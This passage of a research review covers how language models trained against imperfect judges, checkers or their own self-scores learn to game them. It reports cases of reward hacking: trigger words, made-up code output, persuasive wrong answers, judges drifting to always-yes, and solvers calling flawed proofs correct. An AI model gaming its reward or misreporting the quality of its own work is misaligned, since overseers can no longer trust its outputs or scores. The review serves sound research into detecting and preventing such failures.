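| Untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Trained | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The untrained judge gave higher scores from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. At the same acceptance rate, solutions the trained judge accepted were three to five times as likely to be right.

Wu and Raghunathan tested whether explanations help the model apart from verdicts by replacing every verdict with the true one. The untrained judge's explanations still added 5.2 percentage points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained judge's added another 3.2.

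They then trained the solver inside the loop, with the reward still based on the known final answer. Its accuracy on first attempts, with no judge present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems the original model sometimes solved, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on those it never solved. Further ordinary reinforcement learning gave no improvement. Over both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained judge's feedback and to 29.8% when the solver used its own feedback, so about four-fifths of the gain came from practice in revising with a reliable score at the end, rather than from the trained judge. The judge made more difference when it was also available after training, when accuracy after 20 rounds was 43.3%, against 39.4% without it.

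### Learning to write tests

A model can check a program by writing tests and running them. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a program, write tests for it, read the results and revise. Each problem had a known-good program as the external ground truth, and a test the model wrote counted as valid only if that program passed it.

Rewarding valid tests leaves a loophole because an easy test is as valid as a revealing one. Jin and colleagues partly close it by also rewarding tests for any improvement in the next version of the program. The model gets no reward when its program passes its own tests, so it can't gain reward by writing a trivial program to match them.

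During training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 88%. After training, there is no known-good program to filter out the invalid ones. If the model writes ten tests and each independently has an 88% chance of being valid, the chance that all ten are valid is only 28%. The model therefore has to work out whether a failure comes from the program or from the test. It seems to have done this well, because revision broke none of its correct programs on LiveCodeBench.

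Its accuracy there rose from 34.8% on the first version of the program to 38.7% after 25 rounds, although it had trained with at most three rounds. A model trained to write programs in a single try reached 32.8%. Most of the advantage over that model came from being able to test and revise. With eight rounds, a model rewarded mainly for the final program scored 36.1%, and adding the rewards for tests and revisions raised the score to 37.7%.

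### Learning to grade proofs

No answer key or test script can grade an ordinary written proof, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* used mathematicians' scores as the ground truth. They scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The judge's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs.

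A judge could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it described. Mathematicians therefore also graded the judge's critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a second judge on those grades to check whether the reported errors were real. Adding the second judge's assessment to the first judge's reward raised the average quality of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scoring less accurate. But the second judge also produced those quality scores. When Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar arrangement with GPT-5.2 as the second judge, it had little effect.

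A separate judge was not enough to make the solver honest about its own work. Asked to write a proof and assess it, the solver tended to call it correct even when the judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment scores well only if it gives the proof the same score as the judge and the errors it describes are real. A solver that writes a fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if it explains the flaw accurately and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix errors before finishing.

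In its most intensive tests, the trained model wrote 64 proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians who graded the results found that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

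Requiring 64 passes keeps false positives low if the checks are independent. A flaw that each check misses 90% of the time would survive all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. But if the judge wrongly rejects a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof has a 47% chance of failing at least one check. Repetition also can't catch a flaw that the judge always misses.

That limit also matters for training, because repeated checks replaced the mathematicians in scoring proofs for the last two rounds. A proof received a low score if enough critiques found the same level of fault and the second judge confirmed them. If no check found a real error, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert opinion, but a proof with a flaw that every check missed would have entered the training data labeled as correct.

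## Training against a fixed but imperfect judge

A flaw that a judge always misses may affect very few answers in a fixed test set, but training can make those answers common, because the policy learns to write more of whatever the judge accepts. Robustness to optimisation is how well a judge's scores keep tracking true quality while a policy trains to raise them. A judge can lack this robustness even if it is accurate on the test set and never changes.

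### A rare mistake that takes over

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, 69% are plainly wrong and 1% are persuasively wrong. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 99% of the persuasively wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies each share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Answers the judge accepts | Judge's accuracy |
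|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 35% | 89% |
| 1 | 77% | 20% | 3% | 74% | 87% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.3% | 4% | 90% | 86% |
| 10 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 91% | 83% |
| 20 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 92% | 74% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 97% | 19% |

At first, training mostly removes plainly wrong answers, and true accuracy rises to 95%. Once those are gone, the ratio of persuasively wrong answers to correct ones grows by 10% every round, because the judge scores the former 0.99 and the latter 0.90. Persuasively wrong answers outnumber correct ones after 36 rounds. The judge's score rises throughout, so it doesn't show that accuracy is falling.

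A test before training would hardly have revealed the problem, because even a judge that rejected 99% of the persuasive wrong answers would have scored 90% on the initial answers instead of 89%. Making the persuasive answers a hundred times rarer would have delayed the decline by only about 48 rounds. But if the judge had accepted 85% of them instead of 99%, they would have gradually disappeared, because it would have accepted correct answers more often.

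In real training, all the answers come from the same weights, so making one kind more likely also affects the others. A model may never write the rare answer, or it may write a new kind of wrong answer that nobody thought to test.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that judges and checkers make. A random error flips the score with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on something else about the question or answer, such as its wording, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

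Random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, the average reward is higher for right answers than for wrong ones by 1 − f − m. With both error rates at 20%, this gap is 0.6 instead of 1, so the average update is weaker but still points in the right direction. With both at 50%, the gap is zero and the model can't learn from the reward.

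*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on MATH500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Slower learning also means a worse final model if the compute budget is fixed.

Egashira and colleagues added errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models for 500 steps with each version:

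| Checker's error | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips some scores at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

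When the checker rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo, got past the language detector by repeating English words. Both models could then learn arithmetic.

The two trigger words affected accuracy differently because the model behaved differently when using each one. It could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but to use "python" it wrote code and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker.

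Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Among triggers that tended to appear in wrong answers, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared. Their checker always accepted correct answers, so an answer with a trigger could never receive more reward than a correct answer. This makes the results less reassuring than they look next to the three-answer example.

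A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Errors in real judges can be just as easy to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as an answer. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Some false positives do less damage. In another study they cite, incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on separate tests unchanged.

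Search can also find flaws in the software around a judge, even when no model's weights change. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions for rating code from 1 to 5 and kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One rewrite deleted the whole scoring guide. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the software recorded a default of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program kept that rewrite.

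### Paying for claims that nobody checked

A reward can also favour a wrong answer because of its size. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to say whether a program was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r if the model also gave an input that exposed the bug. The answer "correct" earned b without any check, so a model could always earn b by calling a buggy program correct.

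If the model finds a working input with probability p, looking for the bug earns more reward on average when p × r > b. One model started with p = 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b to meet this condition. Honesty did not collapse in any run that started above this threshold. But a very high r caused the opposite error. When p × r was three times b, two models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

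In runs that started just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. On a logic task where p × r started at 0.95b, honesty fell in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% because training raised p. In a control, honest verdicts received r at random, so getting better at the task did not raise their average reward. Honesty collapsed in all four control runs, even though that average started at the same value as in the first four runs.

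### When reward rises and correctness falls

Wrong answers can take over even when the checker accepts them no more often than correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let a be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then a(1 − h), and it falls when

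a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a)

Suppose the checker accepts 80% of answers, and a share h = 30% of those are hacks. If acceptance rises by 1 percentage point in a step, that alone raises the share of correct answers by 0.7 points. But if h also rises by more than 0.875 points, the model gives fewer correct answers even though its reward has gone up.

Whether h rises depends on how the model's parameters link the different kinds of answer. For exact gradient updates, h grows when

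(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

H stands for hacks, G for correct answers and N for rejected ones. Each s is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of its group fastest. The first term is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. Learning to write programs that don't crash might have this effect, if programs that run but skip the difficult cases are the easiest to learn. The second term is never negative, and it grows with h because the reward gradient points more towards hacks when they make up more of the accepted answers.

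Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. The prompts, answers, scores and gradients would be identical if every accepted answer were correct, so no monitor that uses only these can distinguish the two cases. The proof does not apply to someone who reads the answers and knows the subject, because that knowledge is extra information.

In one experiment, a model had to replace digits according to rules, and the checker tested only the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits. The model, which had half a billion parameters, was first fine-tuned on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the checker accepted, and answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

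They then audited some accepted answers against the full solution and added a correction that made the hacks they found less likely. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The setup made both the hack and its detection easy, since each prompt contained the hack and the audits were never wrong.

### The over-optimisation curve

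Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in training on preferences. A large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised a policy against the smaller models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

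gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants. Training the smaller models on more comparisons improved the gold score and reduced the later decline.

Independent noise can't easily explain the decline. If a judge's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score would still mean half a point more quality on average, so quality would not fall as the score rose. The judge's errors must therefore depend on the answers, or the noise must sometimes be extreme.

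*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fit the formula to it. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a policy can safely move, given the amount of preference data behind its judge. It finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore raises this limit on K by only about 2.3. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, but these, like Gao and colleagues' experiments, used a model in place of human raters.

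### Answers that become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems using its own judgments of its answers. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. It wrote four answers to each question and judged them without an answer key, and training favoured the accepted answers over the rejected ones. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

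The training updated a small adapter on the same model that acted as judge, so the judge could have become more lenient. To separate this from changes in the answers, Zhou froze the original judge's weights and had it score answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing to an unchanged judge. Judges from other model families, which had no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers. When a separate Llama judge provided the reward, the acceptance rate still ended up 40 percentage points above true accuracy.

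In a repeat with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. It also can't grow as large when the policy is usually right, because the acceptance rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. When the Qwen model could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was only 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds.

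Telling the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer first, with the candidate's answer still in view, and to accept only a match. The false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. The sample contained only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one mistake, but the drop is still very large. The judge could apparently solve the problems all along, but had been deferring to the answers it saw.

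That comparison re-judged existing answers and involved no new training. In a separate test, Zhou trained the policy with a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy hardly changed, so the method prevented gaming without teaching the model to solve more problems.

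Committing first also gives up the main appeal of self-verification, which is that checking an answer can be easier than solving the problem. The judge has to solve the problem itself, which it could do 93% of the time. On harder programming problems, committing first reduced the inflation for a judge with 8 billion parameters but slightly increased it for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used for writing such as a condolence letter.

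### Gaming a rubric

For open-ended tasks, trainers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A rubric for a condolence letter might reward mentioning the person who died, recalling something about them and offering help. The judge then answers several narrow questions instead of one vague one. But a letter could meet all three criteria and still be hurtful.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, studied both sources of error in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Three leading models that were not used in training served as a reference panel. On the model's medical answers from before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on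 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak judge's reward kept rising long after the panel's score had levelled off. The weak judge's most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming a treatment but not its risks when the criterion asked for both. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

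A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

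The rubric's weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving out something undesirable. A model could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, including false ones. This explanation is based on correlations, because the researchers didn't train with a rebalanced rubric. They also ran each configuration only once and used models as the reference throughout.

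### What the remedies leave open

Combining judges from different model families does not remove the mistakes they share. Zhou required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all accept an answer, and they still accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. When the three together were used as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge that was not part of the reward rose from 56% to 85%. Gupta and Joshi cite a panel of nine leading models whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth only about two independent votes.

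In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting model did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, but only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of score against divergence. In the three-answer example, the divergence is about 1.2 after 3 rounds and 3.4 after 50, so a limit of 1.2 would have worked very well. But a model that succeeds at a task only 1% of the time must reach a divergence of about 4.6 (ln 100) to succeed every time. A limit tight enough to prevent gaming on one task can therefore prevent learning on another.

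Early stopping needs a signal other than the judge's own score, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that uses no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, the signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. However, the signal depends on the same rubric, and it kept improving to the end of the strong-judge runs, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

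The remaining option is to get information about correctness from another source. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every 10 steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required doing it every second step. The models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

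An evaluator that took no part in training may still not be independent. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against judges able to reason at length and learned to fool the separate "gold" judge too, so their scores were inflated in evaluation as well as in training. Running the code, consulting an expert or waiting for the real result is more likely to expose such errors, because these checks don't depend on how convincing an answer looks to a language model. They also take more time or money, and they become less independent if trainers repeatedly use them to choose which version of the model to keep.

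## Training a model against its own judgement

In most of the experiments so far, the judge stayed fixed while the policy trained. A self-judge changes with every update, because the same weights produce both the answers and the scores. Its scores can therefore rise even if the answers don't change.

### Two ways to raise a self-score

Suppose 30% of the programs a model writes to compute a median are correct, and the model accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Its average self-score is 0.41. If it learns to write correct programs 40% of the time, the average rises to 0.48. The average also rises to 0.48 if the model writes the same programs but accepts 30% of the faulty ones.

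In symbols, the expected self-score is

J = E[ V(y) ]

where y is an answer and V(y) is the score the model gives it. The probability of each answer and its score both depend on the same weights, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

∇J = E[ V(y) ∇ log π(y) ] + E[ ∇V(y) ]

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes better-scored answers more likely. The second term raises the scores of answers the model already writes, whether or not they are right. A model that accepts every answer therefore reaches the highest possible J without its answers improving.

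A trainer can block the second term by treating each score as a fixed number during the update, as GRPO does with any reward. But the update still moves the shared weights. If g is the first term and η is a small step size, the score of an answer changes by about

η × g · ∇V(y)

The training objective does not control the sign of this product. If the product is positive for a faulty program, that program scores higher in the next round, and training then makes the model more likely to generate it. Blocking the second term removes the direct push towards leniency, but the judge can still drift.

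A trainer can also reintroduce the second term without noticing. When a judge writes its verdict as text, rewarding the verdict's tokens along with the answer's makes "yes" more likely whenever "yes" earns a reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested two models on three tasks. When self-grades set the reward, the grades rose without matching gains in accuracy, especially in summarisation. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the inflation shrank, but some overconfidence remained.

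The clearest evidence of drift comes from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. In each round, a model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them, and then trained to prefer the ones it had scored higher. The scores were already fixed when each update began, so no gradient passed through them. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond safely to prompts and used GPT-5 as an outside judge of both the answers and the scores. They also flipped some of the model's correct verdicts to see how much error the process could tolerate:

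| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no errors added) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

Zhu and colleagues then made the same first update but froze the judge for the other two rounds. With 72.1% initial agreement, quality fell by a further 0.1 points with the frozen judge and 12.8 points with the changing one. With 17.0% agreement, it fell by a further 6.0 and 48.8 points, respectively. At the lower error rate, wrong verdicts did nearly all their damage by affecting later verdicts.

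Sharing weights can also help. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small enough update that improves the answers also improves the judge if the gradients for the two tasks point in broadly the same direction, and makes it worse if they point in opposite directions. The proof covers only one step, so it doesn't establish when a whole run will collapse.

As a remedy, they restrict the updates. At the start of each round, they calculate which changes to the weights would alter the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, then halve that component of every update. Without the restriction, the quality of Llama-3.2-3B's answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds, even with no added errors. With it, quality ended at 84.4%, so the method prevented most of the damage but produced no improvement. Three stronger models improved with or without the restriction.

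### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied a self-judge on tasks with explicit instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". A stronger model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions in advance. The 7-billion-parameter policy wrote responses and then answered the questions about them, earning a higher reward for more "yes" answers. The researchers measured real performance with IFEval, a test of 541 prompts in which a program checks whether each response follows the instructions.

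They call the main failure always-yes collapse. It can develop as follows:

1. The model says "yes" to some requirements that its responses don't meet. The writer and the judge share the same biases, so the judge is often most overconfident about the responses that the writer produces most easily.
2. Training makes "yes" more likely. This raises the reward on every prompt at once, whereas learning to count bullet points helps only when a prompt specifies their number.
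3. As more failed requirements pass, good and bad responses get similar scores. The remaining differences increasingly reflect the judge's mistakes.
4. Eventually almost every response gets full marks. All the advantages in a group are then zero, so the rewards can no longer correct the writing or the judging.

Without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. If the model had only lost its training signal, its accuracy should have stayed near 73.9%, so some updates probably rewarded worse responses before the signal disappeared. The experiment trained writing and judging together, so it doesn't separate the effect of the direct push towards "yes" from the effect of drift through the shared weights.

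Dash and colleagues added three safeguards. The model judged each checklist item several times, which reduced random variation. It also trained as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. For those responses, an item became a "yes" example if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and a "no" example if at most 37.5% were. Finally, a penalty lowered the rate of "yes" votes on responses that had failed at least one requirement.

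| Judge | Training steps | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Self-judge, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Self-judge, labelled examples, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added | 100 | 76.3% |
| Eight votes per item instead of three | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
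| Separate model, 20 billion parameters | 500 | 84.2% |
| Separate model, 120 billion parameters | 500 | 85.0% |

The full set of safeguards raised accuracy by 3.1 points, but only over 100 steps. The collapse without safeguards appeared in a run four times as long, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards would keep working. The frozen copy is also informative. It couldn't become more lenient, yet training against it produced no gain, so a judge needs to be good as well as stable. (It voted only once per item and had no training as a judge, so the comparison with the self-judge isn't exact.)

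### Rewarding agreement and confidence

A model can also reward itself without writing judgements of its answers. Majority-vote training samples many answers to the same question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards every attempt that gave it. Confidence rewards favour answers to which the model assigns high probability, or text in which its predictions are less uncertain.

These rewards often work well at first. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a problem are right and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones. The right answer wins the vote, so training moves the pass rate from 40% towards 100%. But if 30% of the answers are right and 45% are the same wrong answer, training moves the pass rate towards zero.

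In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on how much one round can raise the probability p of the majority answer:

new p ≤ p × e^(1/β) ÷ [ p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p ]

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model. With β = 1, an answer with a probability of 40% can rise to at most 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 100%, and the model gives in one attempt the answer it previously needed a vote to find. All its attempts then agree, so the vote provides no further training signal.

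Results on individual problems fit this account. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model became more certain of its answer, but training didn't change whether the answer was right. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate majority-vote rewards remain as a small Qwen model trains on mathematics. At first, nearly 95% of the rewards were correct, although only about 70% of the majority answers were. A wrong majority answer can still produce some correct rewards. If three of eight attempts share one wrong answer and the other five each give a different wrong answer, the vote wrongly rewards the three but correctly gives the other five 0. If all eight give the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong.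 Training made the answers more alike, and the share of correct rewards fell to about 80%.

He and colleagues tried five such rewards with many different settings. Nearly all of the runs improved and then got worse, and even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. When they compared seven different models, the share of correct rewards fell below 1% after 34 to 383 steps, depending on the model. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. This suggests that the starting model matters a great deal, but models differ in many ways besides how well their confidence tracks correctness. Zhu and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence on this point because they changed the accuracy of the self-scores while keeping the model the same.

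### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, training with majority voting collapsed on 512 or more problems but not on 128 or fewer. Even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong improved results on a separate test. So, as with the random rewards described earlier, better accuracy doesn't show that the rewards were correct.

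Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of the number of problems. Suppose half of N yes-or-no problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no". Training strengthens each preference, but each problem receives only 1/N of the updates, so this takes longer when there are more problems. Meanwhile, a weight that makes "yes" more likely everywhere receives a push from every problem, and its speed doesn't depend on N. With enough problems, a small chance imbalance has time to grow until the model gives the same answer to all of them. In Ding's simplified model, this happens above roughly

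N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the chance imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared weight, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ therefore cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter.

Ding tested this on a small network that compared the sums of two groups of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse in every run, and restoring it made the network collapse again. Predictions from the network's initial weights were right in only 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk. A bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance because other shared patterns came to determine its answers.

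### Letting the model question the majority

The most common answer to a problem may still come from reasoning that the model can recognise as wrong. In Pan and colleagues' method, the model checks solutions that reached the majority answer and drops the problem if most of its verdicts are negative. It learns to make these judgements by treating the majority answer to each problem as right and the rarest as wrong.

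This kept more than 90% of the rewards correct and raised the accuracy of the remaining majority answers from 75% to 88%. Across three small models, average first-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with majority voting alone. The judge was still weak. It learned to catch only about half of the wrong answers, up from 22%, and rejected about 5% of the right ones. The model judged much less accurately when it had to give verdicts without reasoning first.

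Training lasted for two passes through the problems, and its stability depended on balancing right and wrong examples. Another method lacked this balance, and its judge learned to reject almost everything while final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. A judge can therefore collapse into rejecting almost everything as well as into accepting almost everything.

He and colleagues had more success with a task that is easy to check. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22. It may have to search for 3 × 5 + 7, but can check it with two arithmetic operations. The researchers trained two Qwen models for 500 to 600 steps, using the models' own verdicts as rewards. The accuracy of the rewards fell during the first 200 steps, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. He and colleagues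 argue that such a check stays equally reliable however capable the model becomes. That is true if a calculator does the checking, but a model can still make arithmetic mistakes or start to accept more wrong answers.

### Filtering the problems in self-play

In self-play, a model can write its own problems as well as solve them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had one Qwen model write short Python programs and predict their output. They separately varied the filter on programs and the reward for predictions. The filter kept a program for training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The reward was based either on comparing the prediction with the real output or on the share of 16 attempts that agreed with it.

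They repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language in which a valid program always has exactly one output. In these four runs, the model writing the problems had the same kind of reward as the one solving them:

| Filter | Reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
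| Off | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |

With the filter, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as checking the real output. Without it, the model that wrote Python problems increasingly wrote programs with no stable answer, such as ones that depend on random ordering. An agreement reward is easy to earn on such programs because the attempts only have to match each other. Even a reward based on the real output becomes uninformative if that output changes between runs.

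Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the reward. The Python results support this, but in the artificial language, a reward based on the real output prevented collapse without the filter. The filter also uses a Python interpreter to establish which problems have a definite answer, so it isn't a form of self-judgement, even though it doesn't give the model the answers.

They then let some rejected programs through. At 5% leakage, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at 20% leakage, but only 0.4% at 40%. An average that included other kinds of problem did not show this collapse. It was still slightly above its starting level at 40% leakage and fell below it only at 70%.

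These rates are the share of rejected programs that got through, not the share of bad programs in the training data. The threshold may also be less clear than it looks. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% when the filter stayed strict.

### Can a closed loop create knowledge?

The usual argument against a closed loop has two premises: a model with no outside input gets no new information about the world, and it can't gain knowledge without such information.

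The first premise is correct. A model that never learned a fact may guess it by chance, but nothing in the loop can show which guess was right. However, many systems that people describe as self-improving do receive outside input:

| Training method | Outside input | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-scored answers (Zhu and colleagues) | Prompts | Three models improved, one got much worse | 3 rounds |
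| Majority vote (He and colleagues) | Problems | Early gains, then collapse on large sets | Collapse by about 1,000 steps |
| Majority vote with a self-judge (Pan and colleagues) | Problems | Improved | 2 passes through the problems |
| Countdown with a self-judge (He and colleagues) | Problems | Improved | 500 to 600 steps |
| Checklists with safeguards (Dash and colleagues) | Prompts, checklists from a stronger model, labelled examples | Gained 3.1 points | 100 steps |
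| Filtered self-play (Pu and colleagues) | 32 starting tasks, an interpreter | Large gains, then no further progress | Up to 700 steps |

Researchers also bring in outside knowledge when they use labelled tests to choose settings. Dash and colleagues, for example, tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each method.

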